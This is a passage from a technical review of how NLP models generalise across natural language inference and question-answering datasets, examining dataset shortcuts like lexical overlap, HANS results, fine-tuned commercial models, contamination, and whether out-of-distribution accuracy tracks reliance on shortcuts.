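Suppose the model scores 85% on MNLI at one point, and the curves predict 80% on SNLI and 56% on HANS. If it scores 83% and 53%, the residuals are +3 and −3. If the residuals have opposite signs at most points, the correlation is negative, and a model that does better than predicted on SNLI tends to do worse than predicted on HANS.

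No pair of test sets was consistently correlated across models. Two sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were not stronger in larger models, and neither training corpus gave a clearer pattern than the other. Fitting straight lines instead of flexible curves made little difference. Boglioni and colleagues concluded that researchers need several test sets to judge how well a model generalises.

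That advice is sensible, but the correlations are weak evidence about whether SNLI can stand in for HANS. They compare stages in the training of one model rather than different finished models. Many of the smaller models also stayed within a few points of 50% on HANS throughout training, so much of what remains after the subtraction could be noise. Noise would produce inconsistent correlations even if two test sets measured related skills. The accuracies in the table are more direct evidence against relying on one test set.

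### Can 128 examples teach a shortcut?

The low HANS scores in this experiment may not come from artifacts in MNLI. At the rate McCoy and colleagues found, a random sample of 128 MNLI pairs would contain fewer than one pair with full overlap on average. That is hardly enough for a model to learn that full overlap means entailment, although the model could learn a more general link between similar sentences and the answer "Yes".

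Removing the neutral examples could also have caused errors. Many of HANS's non-entailed pairs are neutral. For example, if the doctor near the actor danced, the actor may or may not have danced. In training, "No" always meant that the hypothesis contradicted the premise, so the models were never trained to answer "No" when the hypothesis was merely uncertain. A model that interpreted the sentence about the doctor correctly could still have answered "Yes". Separate accuracies for the entailed and non-entailed halves of HANS would help show whether this happened, but Boglioni and colleagues report only the overall accuracy.

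Rajaee and colleagues found that very little training can produce errors of this kind, at least in BERT. They also turned NLI into a prompt, and they included neutral examples by using "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the possible answers. They then trained BERT on small samples from MNLI. Accuracies are in percent.

| Setting for the number of training examples | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
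|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 45.6 | 73.2 | 34.4 |
| 32 | 46.9 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| 128 | 52.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

Before training, BERT showed almost no preference for either answer on HANS. After training on 32 examples, it labeled nearly every HANS example "entailment", although it had barely begun to learn the task. As in the 100 longer runs, the model learned the shortcut much more easily than the grammar.

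Rajaee and colleagues then balanced the training examples so that each level of overlap was equally common with every label and overlap gave little or no information about the answer. The preference weakened but did not disappear. At the 128-example setting, BERT still scored 95.7% on HANS's entailed pairs and 7.7% on the others, though results varied widely between runs at several other settings. Something other than an artifact of the training data must contribute, perhaps a general tendency to treat similar sentences as equivalent. A failure on HANS is therefore stronger evidence that a model relies on overlap than of where it learned to do so.

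When the number of MNLI examples increased from 32 to 128, OPT-30B's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 86.8% on SNLI but only from 52.3% to 59.3% on HANS. Someone who looked only at SNLI would have thought the model had nearly mastered the task.

### Small models trained to imitate larger ones

In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) trained models on much larger samples of MNLI and tested them on both SNLI and HANS. They studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce both the correct labels and the label probabilities of a larger "teacher". The students were a small DeBERTa, a model of the same general type as BERT, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a generative language model.

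They compared standard distillation with two methods that use rewritten examples. For both, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each training pair in several ways while keeping its label. Some versions changed the lexical overlap, others the negation, the length or the grammar. The first method simply trained the student on all the versions. The second also measured D, the average disagreement between the teacher's predictions for different versions of the same pair, and gave the teacher's predictions for that pair the weight:

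w = exp(−D/τ)

With τ = 1, a pair has a weight of 1 if the teacher's predictions never changed and 0.61 if D = 0.5. The student therefore imitates the teacher less where superficial changes alter the teacher's predictions. The table gives accuracies in percent. Its last column gives the drop from MNLI to SNLI in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Student and training | MNLI | SNLI | HANS | Source-baseline drop |
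|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, standard | 82.0 | 78.3 | 52.3 | 3.8 |
| DeBERTa, rewritten examples | 85.3 | 80.2 | 61.0 | 5.1 |
| DeBERTa, rewritten and weighted | 84.7 | 80.9 | 61.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5, standard | 81.9 | 78.3 | 51.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5, rewritten examples | 82.5 | 77.0 | 52.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5, rewritten and weighted | 83.2 | 80.6 | 55.0 | 2.6 |

With standard training, both students' accuracy drops slightly on SNLI and is close to 50% on HANS, much like BERT's. Rewriting and weighting together raised DeBERTa's accuracy on HANS by 9.1 points, but its drop on SNLI stayed at 3.8 points. With rewriting alone, HANS accuracy rose by 8.6 points while the drop on SNLI grew. Anyone choosing between standard training and rewriting by the smaller drop would have chosen the model that does worse on HANS.

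The full method raised the student's accuracy by 2.7 points on SNLI and by almost as much on MNLI, so the drop between the two corpora barely changed.

Training on more data had a similar effect. When Kannangara and Dutta used the full method and increased the MNLI training examples from 5,000 to 50,000, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 68.2% on HANS and from 79.7% to 82.7% on SNLI. The drop grew from 3.5 to 4.7 points. More than half of the gain on HANS came between 8,000 and 10,000 examples, while accuracy on SNLI rose by less than a point over the same range.

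The rewritten examples deliberately vary overlap, so the higher HANS scores probably reflect less reliance on overlap. But the experiment does not answer the question in the paper's title, because its tables contain no scores for the teachers. A student that fails on HANS could have copied a shortcut from its teacher or learned one from MNLI by itself.

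## Fine-tuned large language models on the same test

In the 2019 experiment, BERT-base lost 14.9 points when it was trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI. Many newer models lose much less. In *Investigating the Generalizability of Pretrained Language Models across Multiple Dimensions*, Dutt, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2024) trained four families of pretrained models on all of SNLI, three times each, and tested them on MNLI, HANS and other sets. Accuracies are in percent, and the drop is in percentage points.

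| Model | SNLI | MNLI matched | HANS | Drop, SNLI→MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.6 | 73.5 | 58.1 | 17.1 |
| BERT-large | 91.1 | 76.6 | 58.1 | 14.5 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.4 | 75.5 | 65.8 | 14.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.4 | 80.2 | 65.9 | 11.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6 | 85.0 | 73.7 | 7.6 |
| T5-base | 89.7 | 81.4 | 63.3 | 8.3 |
| T5-large | 92.1 | 87.3 | 71.6 | 4.8 |

These models' scores are within 3 points of each other on SNLI, but almost 14 points apart on MNLI. Size alone doesn't explain their order on MNLI, since T5-base, with 220 million parameters, transfers better than the much larger OPT.

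T5 may have led because it had already seen MNLI, which was among the labelled tasks used to train the original T5 release. Dutt and colleagues also trained each model with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones, and the results are consistent with this explanation. LoRA lowered MNLI accuracy by 3 to 18 points for the other families, but T5-large scored 87.5% with it, slightly more than with full training.

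Across all 72 trained models, accuracy on HANS had a rank correlation of 0.76 with accuracy on MNLI and 0.82 with accuracy on the SNLI test set. MNLI accuracy was therefore no better than SNLI accuracy at predicting which models would do well on HANS. Both correlations are high because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. But among the 100 runs of a single BERT model, MNLI scores were of little use for predicting HANS accuracy.

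### Three commercial models

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, ran the test on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R. Customers can upload examples for the company to fine-tune a copy of such a model, but they cannot change the training method, which rules out most debiasing methods. Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 SNLI examples, less than 2% of the corpus, which cost about $5 for each GPT-4o-mini model. For comparison, they trained encoder models, the type that includes BERT, on all of SNLI. The commercial models' scores are averages over five runs. Accuracies are in percent, and the drops were calculated from unrounded figures.

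| Model | SNLI | MNLI matched | Drop | Average of six harder sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6 | 85.8 | 6.8 | 42.6 |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.1 | 87.8 | 5.4 | 48.4 |
| Command R | 91.1 | 87.0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 86.9 | 5.5 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 88.3 | 4.3 | 65.9 |

These models score almost the same on MNLI. DeBERTa-large comes second, half a point behind Gemini, but trails Gemini by 17.5 points on the harder sets.

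The harder sets are WANLI, COPA-NLI, the three rounds of ANLI, and the implied entailments from INLI. In COPA-NLI, the task is to choose the more likely of two causes or effects. In INLI's implied entailments, the premise suggests the hypothesis without stating it. Whether the encoders' low scores reveal shortcuts depends partly on how people made these sets, especially ANLI and WANLI.

### How people and models built ANLI and WANLI

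ANLI's writers had to fool a model and immediately saw what probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and if they disagreed, a third decided. The test sets include only model errors confirmed this way.

In the first round, people wrote examples to fool BERT-large trained on SNLI and MNLI, so that model scores 0% on the round by construction. Nie and colleagues then switched to groups of RoBERTa models and added each round's examples to the training data for the next. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scores 25.4% on the second round and 22.1% on the third, well below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

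This makes ANLI an unfair test for comparing encoders with later models. In Stacey and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa-large scored 29.4% and 28.3% on the last two rounds, while Gemini scored 64.1% and 61.5%. Part of the gap exists because ANLI's writers had searched for RoBERTa's weaknesses and not Gemini's. That can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini also leads DeBERTa-large by 24 points on COPA-NLI.

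For WANLI, a language model wrote the examples and people labelled them. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and found the quarter of examples on which its confidence in the right label varied most during training. Such examples are less likely to contain a clue that gives the label away.
2. For each of these, they found the four most similar examples with the same label, as measured by RoBERTa's internal vectors. They gave all five to GPT-3 and had it write new pairs on the same pattern.
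3. They kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most between saved stages of training.
4. Two crowd workers reviewed each pair, and could correct it, discard it or leave it as it was before choosing a label.

In one MNLI example, each part has a 5 percent chance of being free of defects, so each has a 95 percent chance of having a defect. GPT-3 used this pattern to write "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

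WANLI's hypotheses reveal less about the label than MNLI's. After Liu and colleagues balanced the labels, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an equally large sample of MNLI. The words that predict a label also mostly differ between the two datasets, apart from "not" and "no". A model that relies on MNLI's clues should therefore do worse on WANLI, and RoBERTa-large does score lower on WANLI when trained on MNLI (64.6%) than when trained on WANLI (75.4%).

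But on WANLI, the encoders do about as well as the commercial models. DeBERTa-large scores 61.6%, Gemini 62.6% and GPT-4o-mini 60.6%. Noisy labels may be one reason. When two workers left a pair unchanged but chose different labels, Liu and colleagues picked one of the labels at random. Even a model trained on WANLI gets a quarter of the WANLI test set wrong.

### The same model before and after fine-tuning

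Gemini and DeBERTa differ in size, pretraining and architecture, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of these differences. Stacey and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini before fine-tuning. If a model's accuracy on a test set changes after fine-tuning, neither its pretraining nor the difficulty of the set can be the cause, because both stayed the same. Accuracies are in percent.

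| Test set | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after | Gemini, before | Gemini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.0 | 92.5 | 82.4 | 92.6 |
| MNLI matched | 84.6 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 88.3 |
| MNLI mismatched | 85.1 | 87.2 | 82.5 | 88.5 |
| FEVER-NLI (factual claims) | 73.5 | 71.2 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| SciTail | 84.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| INLI, other pairs | 87.3 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| *Average of the five easier sets* | 83.0 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 81.4 |
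| ANLI round 1 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 79.7 | 72.7 |
| ANLI round 2 | 63.9 | 58.1 | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| ANLI round 3 | 58.3 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 61.5 |
| WANLI | 64.9 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| COPA-NLI | 63.6 | 56.2 | 92.3 | 75.8 |
| INLI, implied entailments | 60.8 | 61.4 | 85.1 | 58.8 |
| *Average of the six harder sets* | 64.8 | 59.6 | 76.9 | 65.9 |

Gemini gains 10 points on SNLI and 2 on the easier sets, but loses 11 on the harder sets. GPT-4o-mini loses 3 points on the easier sets.

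Fine-tuning on SNLI made both models better at MNLI, but it also created the gap between their scores on the two corpora. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored almost the same on both. Its accuracy then rose by 7.5 points on SNLI and 2.3 on MNLI, which left its MNLI score 5.5 points lower. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned model's scores could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made it worse at MNLI.

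Whether a set counts as easy or hard depends partly on the effect of fine-tuning. Stacey and colleagues called a set hard if GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it after training on SNLI. ANLI's first round counts as hard only because fine-tuning lowered the model's score from 77.0% to 66.0%. If the sets were divided by GPT-4o-mini's scores before fine-tuning, it would lose 4.0 points on the hard sets and 4.7 on the easy ones, so this model's losses aren't specific to difficult examples. The label "hard" doesn't fit COPA-NLI and the implied entailments well for Gemini, which did better on them than on SNLI before fine-tuning. Those two sets account for about two thirds of Gemini's loss.

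The control is also flawed because it changes two things at once, the fine-tuning and the use of written reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the prompt contained three solved examples with written-out reasoning, which encourages a model to reason before it answers. Stacey and colleagues did not train the fine-tuned models to do this. Losing the written reasoning would probably hurt most on problems that take several steps, and Nie and colleagues found that 38% of the examples they checked from ANLI's first round involve numbers, often dates or ages.

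A result from prompted models supports this explanation. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models on MNLI and ANLI without fine-tuning. The seven that answered directly all scored higher on MNLI. Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned first, scored 71.8% on MNLI and 77.9% on ANLI. That is one model on 400 items per task, but it suggests that reasoning helps more on ANLI than on MNLI. If so, removing reasoning could lower ANLI scores even if the model learned no new shortcut.

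Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's loss on the harder sets had happened by 5,000 SNLI examples, when it averaged 59.7%, compared with 59.6% after both 10,000 and 20,000. A switch to direct answers would produce this pattern, but so could a shortcut if the model learned it quickly, as BERT did with lexical overlap. On SciTail, however, accuracy kept falling, from 84.6% before training to 76.5%, 72.6% and 69.7% at the three training sizes. Something in the SNLI examples themselves must have caused the later part of that decline.

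### Shortcuts or SNLI's conventions

Fine-tuning may also teach a model how SNLI's workers used the labels, which can lower its accuracy on other corpora even if it learns no artifact. Gemini's results on INLI are the best evidence of this effect. In one INLI premise, whispers follow Mrs. Lopez down the street as she adds rubbish to her overgrown lawn. The hypothesis that the neighbours gossiped about her neglect follows almost directly, while the hypothesis that they dislike how she neglects her property is an implied entailment.

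Fine-tuning lowered Gemini's accuracy on the implied entailments by 26 points and left its accuracy on the other INLI pairs almost unchanged. Unfamiliar text is an unlikely cause, since both groups of pairs use the same kind of premise. SNLI required entailed captions to be definitely true, so a statement that the original caption only suggested would normally have been labeled neutral. A model that learned this standard would reject many implied entailments.

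A shortcut could cause the same errors, because SNLI's neutral hypotheses often add a feeling or a reason, and a statement that the neighbours dislike something resembles these. The loss of written reasoning may also contribute. Fine-tuning on SNLI had no such effect on GPT-4o-mini, which already missed 39% of the implied entailments beforehand.

COPA-NLI doesn't separate the explanations either. In one example, the premise is that an item came in bubble wrap, and the hypothesis is that "It was fragile" is a more likely cause than "It was small". Each pair appears twice, the second time with the two causes swapped and the label reversed. A model that ignored word order would score 50%, but so would one that treated every claim about likelihood as neutral.

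The rise on MNLI is equally ambiguous, because MNLI shares both SNLI's labelling convention and some of its artifacts. Those artifacts do not help on ANLI's test sets, so a model that had come to rely on them would lose accuracy there, as both models did. One could test this by grouping the examples in each target set according to whether SNLI's artifacts point to the right label and comparing the changes in accuracy between groups, but Stacey and colleagues did not.

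They did change the training data for a different purpose, replacing 15% of the SNLI examples with short pairs on other subjects, from railways to song lyrics. GPT-4o-mini had written and labelled these pairs before it was fine-tuned. Training on the mixture raised its accuracy on SciTail from 72.6% to 81.7%, without any loss on SNLI. The other 85% of the examples still contained all of SNLI's usual clues, so the gain suggests that much of the earlier drop in accuracy on SciTail came from training only on captions and SNLI's use of the labels. On the implied entailments, however, the model scored 9 points lower than after training on SNLI alone. The new pairs were simple, and may have made the model apply the entailment label more strictly.

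### Training on MNLI and testing on SNLI

In an appendix, Stacey and colleagues report fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 MNLI examples instead. The first two rows are in percent, and the last two are in percentage points.

| | SNLI→MNLI | MNLI→SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 92.5 | 90.7 |
| Accuracy on the target | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Source-baseline drop | 5.5 | −0.7 |
| Target-baseline gap | 3.8 | 1.1 |

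The MNLI-trained model scores slightly higher on SNLI than on MNLI, and only about a point below the SNLI-trained model. SNLI→MNLI is now the harder direction by both measures. In the 2019 results, MNLI→SNLI was harder for all six models when measured by the target-baseline gap. One possible reason for the change is that a model learns fewer of SNLI's weaker clues from 10,000 examples than from 550,000, which would give the SNLI-trained baseline less of an unfair advantage.

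The MNLI-trained model looks nearly perfect by this test but averages 56.8% on the harder sets, below the SNLI-trained model (59.6%) and the original GPT-4o-mini (64.8%). It scores 50.1% on COPA-NLI, which is chance level, and gets only 47.1% of the implied entailments right. A negative drop therefore didn't mean that fine-tuning had preserved the model's wider ability.

### Models that may have seen the target corpus

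The cross-corpus test depends on the target corpus being new to the model. BERT learned language from books and Wikipedia, but large language models learn from much of the public web, where SNLI and MNLI have been available for years. Their training data may therefore include test material, a problem called contamination. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their commercial models may have seen some of the test sets, and outsiders cannot check because the companies don't publish the training data.

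Contamination can take several forms. A model may have been trained on only the premises, which is likely, since SNLI's come from public captions and many of MNLI's from published documents. It may have been trained on whole pairs with their labels and memorised the answers. Or it may have learned from MNLI's training examples without any test pairs. The last case is especially problematic for the cross-corpus test because the model would already have learned MNLI's artifacts and conventions. If it were fine-tuned on SNLI and tested on MNLI, its accuracy would drop only slightly even if it relied on shortcuts, and searching for copied test pairs would not reveal the problem.

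Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, looked for memorised test items in two models that they had trained themselves, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They scored each test example by the share of its tokens that belonged to an eight-token sequence also found in the training data. They then removed the examples with high scores and checked whether accuracy fell:

estimated gain = accuracy on the full test set − accuracy on the clean part

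Many SNLI and MNLI examples overlapped with the training data, probably because of their premises, but the estimated gain from this overlap was close to zero. HANS had almost no overlap. This is useful evidence that overlap did not inflate the larger model's scores. It is weak evidence for the smaller model, which never scored above chance on any of the three datasets and so had no gain to detect.

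Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the published training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for 13-word sequences from MNLI and ANLI. They found 21% of MNLI's premises and about 72% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia. They found only 1% to 4% of hypotheses with at least 13 words. Their method cannot find shorter hypotheses, which include many of MNLI's. They did not search for SNLI.

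The scores before fine-tuning also count against large-scale memorisation. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini scored between 82% and 85% on SNLI and MNLI, well below encoders trained on these corpora, and a model that remembered the labels should have done better. OLMo 3's scores are more suspicious. With no examples in the prompt, its 7-billion-parameter version got 88.8% on MNLI, more than GPT-4o (81.5%) and slightly more than RoBERTa-base trained on MNLI (87.8%). Labelled NLI examples in its training data would explain this score, but the score doesn't prove they were there.

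Talman and Chatzikyriakidis avoided this problem by creating new test items. The items were for models in use in November 2026, including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whereas the fine-tuning results above cover commercial models from 2024 and early 2025. The premises came from Wikipedia pages created after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some by MNLI's instructions and some by instructions that ruled out known clues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answer. The labels agreed on 368 pairs, of which 168 were in MNLI's style, 148 were free of the known clues, and the other 52 came from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

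They removed all the nouns from the pairs and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

On the original MNLI, for example, RoBERTa-base has a normal accuracy of 87.8% and an R of 72, so it labels about 73% of the pairs correctly when the nouns are removed. On the new items, all eight large language models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MNLI's style than on those without the clues. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed function words such as "not" instead of nouns, the models kept more of their performance on the pairs without the clues. Memorisation cannot explain these results, because none of the models could have seen the new items.

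This is good evidence that current models can use MNLI's clues. It is weaker evidence that they rely on those clues when the sentences are intact, since a person who had to guess the label of a pair without nouns might also choose "contradiction" on seeing "not". The models were also prompted, not fine-tuned on one corpus and tested on another, so the results don't show how large the drop between SNLI and MNLI would be for a model released in 2026.

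## A direct check of the method in question answering

NLI researchers often use accuracy on a second corpus to judge which of several models has learned the better rule. This works only if the most accurate models on that corpus also rely least on shortcuts. Which model appears to generalise best often depends on the NLI test set, as with SNLI and HANS, but few NLI studies have compared a ranking by accuracy on a second corpus with a ranking by measured reliance on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues made this comparison for question answering in August 2025.

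Štefánik and colleagues studied a version of question answering in which a model receives a passage and a question and marks the words in the passage that answer it. The usual training corpus for this task is SQuAD, for which crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested ten models trained on SQuAD, five popular downloads and five they had trained themselves. They ran each model on SQuAD's validation set and five other datasets, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

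### Measuring reliance on five shortcuts

For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation set into questions that the shortcut can solve and questions that it cannot. Reliance is the relative fall in accuracy from the first group to the second. For example, a model that scores 90% on the first group and 81% on the second has a reliance of 10%.

| Shortcut | Choose an answer that | Relative fall across the ten models (%) |
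|---|---|---|
| Question-word distance | is close to words from the question | 4.1 to 11.6 |
| Entity match | is the first name of the right type, such as a person for "who" | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| Keyword match | shares rare words with the question | 0.2 to 3.6 |
| Shared words | contains words from the question | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Answer length | has a particular length | 10.2 to 16.8 |

The method comes from *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023). It splits the questions into two groups at the point that gives the largest difference in scores. To guard against chance, it repeatedly draws 800 questions from each group, then compares the low end of the better group's scores with the high end of the other group's.

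This method, like the division of NLI test sets into easy and hard examples, can make difficulty look like a shortcut. Mikula and colleagues therefore scored SQuAD's human annotators against one another in the same way. Of the shortcuts, only answer length made a considerable difference for people, probably because it is harder to decide where a long answer begins and ends. Most models relied on length to a similar degree, so much of the largest fall in the table may be due to difficulty rather than a shortcut.

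### Do the two rankings agree?

Štefánik and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Here a positive value means models with higher accuracy tend to rely less on shortcuts.

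Ten models form 45 pairs. Ranking the models by accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, puts 40 pairs in the same order as ranking them by average reliance, and 4 in the opposite order. The remaining pair is tied on reliance. With the standard correction for ties, τ is 0.81. For Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, 24 pairs agree and 20 disagree, so τ is only 0.09.

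The table gives τ for all six test sets. The first two columns of values come from Štefánik and colleagues, and the last is calculated from their published ranks.

| Test set | Average of five shortcuts | Question-word distance only | Average without answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD validation | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
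| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Accuracy on SearchQA or Natural Questions is a much worse guide to reliance than accuracy on the ordinary SQuAD validation set, which would have been a better basis for choosing a model. The paper's summary table gives slightly different values for TriviaQA (0.87) and AdversarialQA (0.78), but this report uses 0.81 and 0.76, which match the values calculated from the published ranks.

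The other three outside datasets seem slightly better than SQuAD, but the evidence is weak. With ten models, τ for two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.25, and TriviaQA's advantage over SQuAD comes from a few pairs of models. That advantage also depends on the answer-length shortcut. Without that shortcut, SQuAD's validation set does as well as NewsQA and better than the other four, so these results do not show that any outside dataset detects shortcuts better than the ordinary test.

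Even the high values mostly reflect one shortcut, question-word distance. For the other four, no outside dataset has a τ above 0.58. Some of the agreement probably comes from the general quality of the models, since BERT-base is the least accurate on most of the test sets and also relies most on shortcuts. A model that answers nearly everything correctly cannot differ much in accuracy between two groups of questions, whatever rule it uses.

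The rankings agree less about the best models, which matter most to someone choosing one. TriviaQA puts four pairs of models in the opposite order, and three of those pairs are drawn from the four models that rely least on shortcuts. NewsQA and Natural Questions both rank T5-large first, although its average relative fall is 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-large, which relies least on shortcuts. But about three quarters of that difference comes from answer length, so T5-large may not be a bad choice.

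### Why Natural Questions is a poor guide

The low value for Natural Questions is surprising. SQuAD's workers could see the passage as they wrote, so their questions often repeat words from the sentence that contains the answer. The people who typed the questions in Natural Questions had not seen the passage, so the question-word artifact should be weaker there, and models that rely on it should lose more accuracy.

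Natural Questions does not generally favour a different kind of model from SQuAD. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained and tested 20 modelling approaches separately on each of several datasets, and the rankings on SQuAD and Natural Questions agreed closely (τ = 0.84). In the transfer experiment, where every model was trained on SQuAD, the corresponding τ is only about 0.13. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that testing SQuAD-trained models on Natural Questions changes their ranking.

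Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format of the datasets is the cause. Their version of Natural Questions contains references within the text, and SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections. If some models handle these better than others, accuracy mainly reflects that ability. They did not test this by removing the markers, but if they are right, this is another case where unfamiliar text hides differences in how much models rely on shortcuts.

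### Shortcuts in the outside datasets

To find out whether the datasets share shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each one and, as before, used SQuAD's validation set to measure the model's reliance on shortcuts. The average relative fall was 3.2% after training on SQuAD or Natural Questions, 3.1% for NewsQA and 2.8% for AdversarialQA. It was much larger for TriviaQA (15.3%) and SearchQA (16.2%). All the other datasets therefore taught the same kinds of shortcut as SQuAD to some extent.

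The two largest figures may exaggerate the difference. SQuAD was new to these models, and if their overall scores on it were low, even a modest drop in points would be a large relative drop.

A good test set was not necessarily a good training set. TriviaQA had the highest τ as a test set, but training on it produced one of the models most reliant on shortcuts. Natural Questions was the worst test set, yet training on it led to no more reliance on shortcuts than training on SQuAD. AdversarialQA, whose question writers tried to fool a model, did well both as a test set and as a training set.

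Mikula and colleagues had already found that a model's accuracy on outside datasets can rise along with its reliance on a shortcut. They debiased BERT-base by making it less confident on examples that a shortcut could solve. When they targeted question-word distance, the average score on three outside datasets rose by 2.8 points, but so did measured reliance on that shortcut, by 1.1 points. Learned-Mixin, one of the methods tested on the fourteen NLI sets, reduced reliance the most on average but lowered the outside scores by 5.3 points. Choosing between the two methods by outside accuracy would therefore have favored the one that was worse at removing shortcuts.

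### What carries over to NLI

The values of τ do not transfer to natural language inference, because they depend on the datasets, models and shortcuts tested. SNLI could be as informative about MNLI-trained models as TriviaQA is about SQuAD-trained ones, or as uninformative as Natural Questions. Researchers in natural language inference also need to check a target corpus before using it to rank models, and to compare it with the source corpus's own test set.

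The existing NLI evidence is not encouraging. In results from Zhou et al. and Dutt et al., neither SNLI nor MNLI clearly predicted accuracy on HANS better than the other. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports mostly small rank correlations between MNLI accuracy and accuracy on challenge sets, but its models' MNLI scores differed by at most about a point.

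NLI has enough known shortcuts for this experiment, although Štefánik and colleagues write that they could not extend their study to it because they could identify only three, the ones that HANS tests. Those three are all forms of lexical overlap, so they would not give three independent rankings, but negation and other give-away words are also well documented.

### The equivalent NLI experiment

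An NLI version could run as follows.

1. Train about 30 models of different designs and sizes on MNLI alone, with several random seeds each. With 30 models, the standard deviation of τ for unrelated rankings falls from 0.25 to 0.13.
2. Measure each model's reliance on overlap, negation, give-away words and hypothesis length, using held-out MNLI examples where the shortcut gives the right label and others where it gives a wrong one.
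3. Freeze the models, test them on SNLI and several other corpora, and rank them by accuracy on each. Rank them by source-baseline drop as well, since researchers often report it.
4. Calculate τ between each of these rankings and the ranking by reliance. Do the same for accuracy on MNLI's own test set.
5. Repeat the comparison among models with similar MNLI accuracy, so that general quality does not produce the agreement.

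Testing on SNLI would help identify the model that relies least on shortcuts if SNLI's τ were clearly higher than that of MNLI's own test set.

The second step is harder in NLI than in question answering. If the artifact is overlap, all the examples where relying on it gives the wrong answer are neutral pairs or contradictions, so a model that seldom answered "entailment" would seem not to rely on overlap. Both groups therefore need the same mix of labels. Natural exceptions to the shortcut can also be too rare. At the rate McCoy and colleagues found in the training data, MNLI's matched development set would contain only six or seven pairs with full overlap and no entailment, so researchers would have to write or edit examples for that shortcut. They would also need human scores on both groups, as in the SQuAD study, to separate the effect of the shortcut from differences in difficulty.

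Reporting results for parts of each target corpus would also help. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooling very different examples can produce a strong correlation between source and target accuracy. SNLI's few non-entailed pairs with full overlap are one group worth reporting separately.

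### Two studies from other tasks

Training on each corpus and testing on the other can reveal a shortcut when the artifact is strong in only one of them. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a multilingual model to detect fake news in Urdu. In the Ax-to-Grind corpus, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, while in the Notri-Fact corpus both kinds average 160 to 170. When trained on Notri-Fact, the model scored 77.3% on Ax-to-Grind. When trained on Ax-to-Grind, it labelled 99.7% of Notri-Fact's articles fake and scored 50.1%, as one would expect if it had learned that long articles are fake.

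As a control, Haroon cut Ax-to-Grind's articles to at most 50 words for both training and testing. Accuracy on that corpus fell only from 92.9% to 92.2%, so the model could do well with much less information about length. This does not show that the original model had relied on length. A better check would have been to train the model on the shortened articles and then test it on Notri-Fact. Length also cannot easily explain a similar failure in English, where accuracy fell to 50.0% on a second corpus. That model was given only the first 256 tokens of articles that averaged more than 1,100, which removed most of the difference in length.

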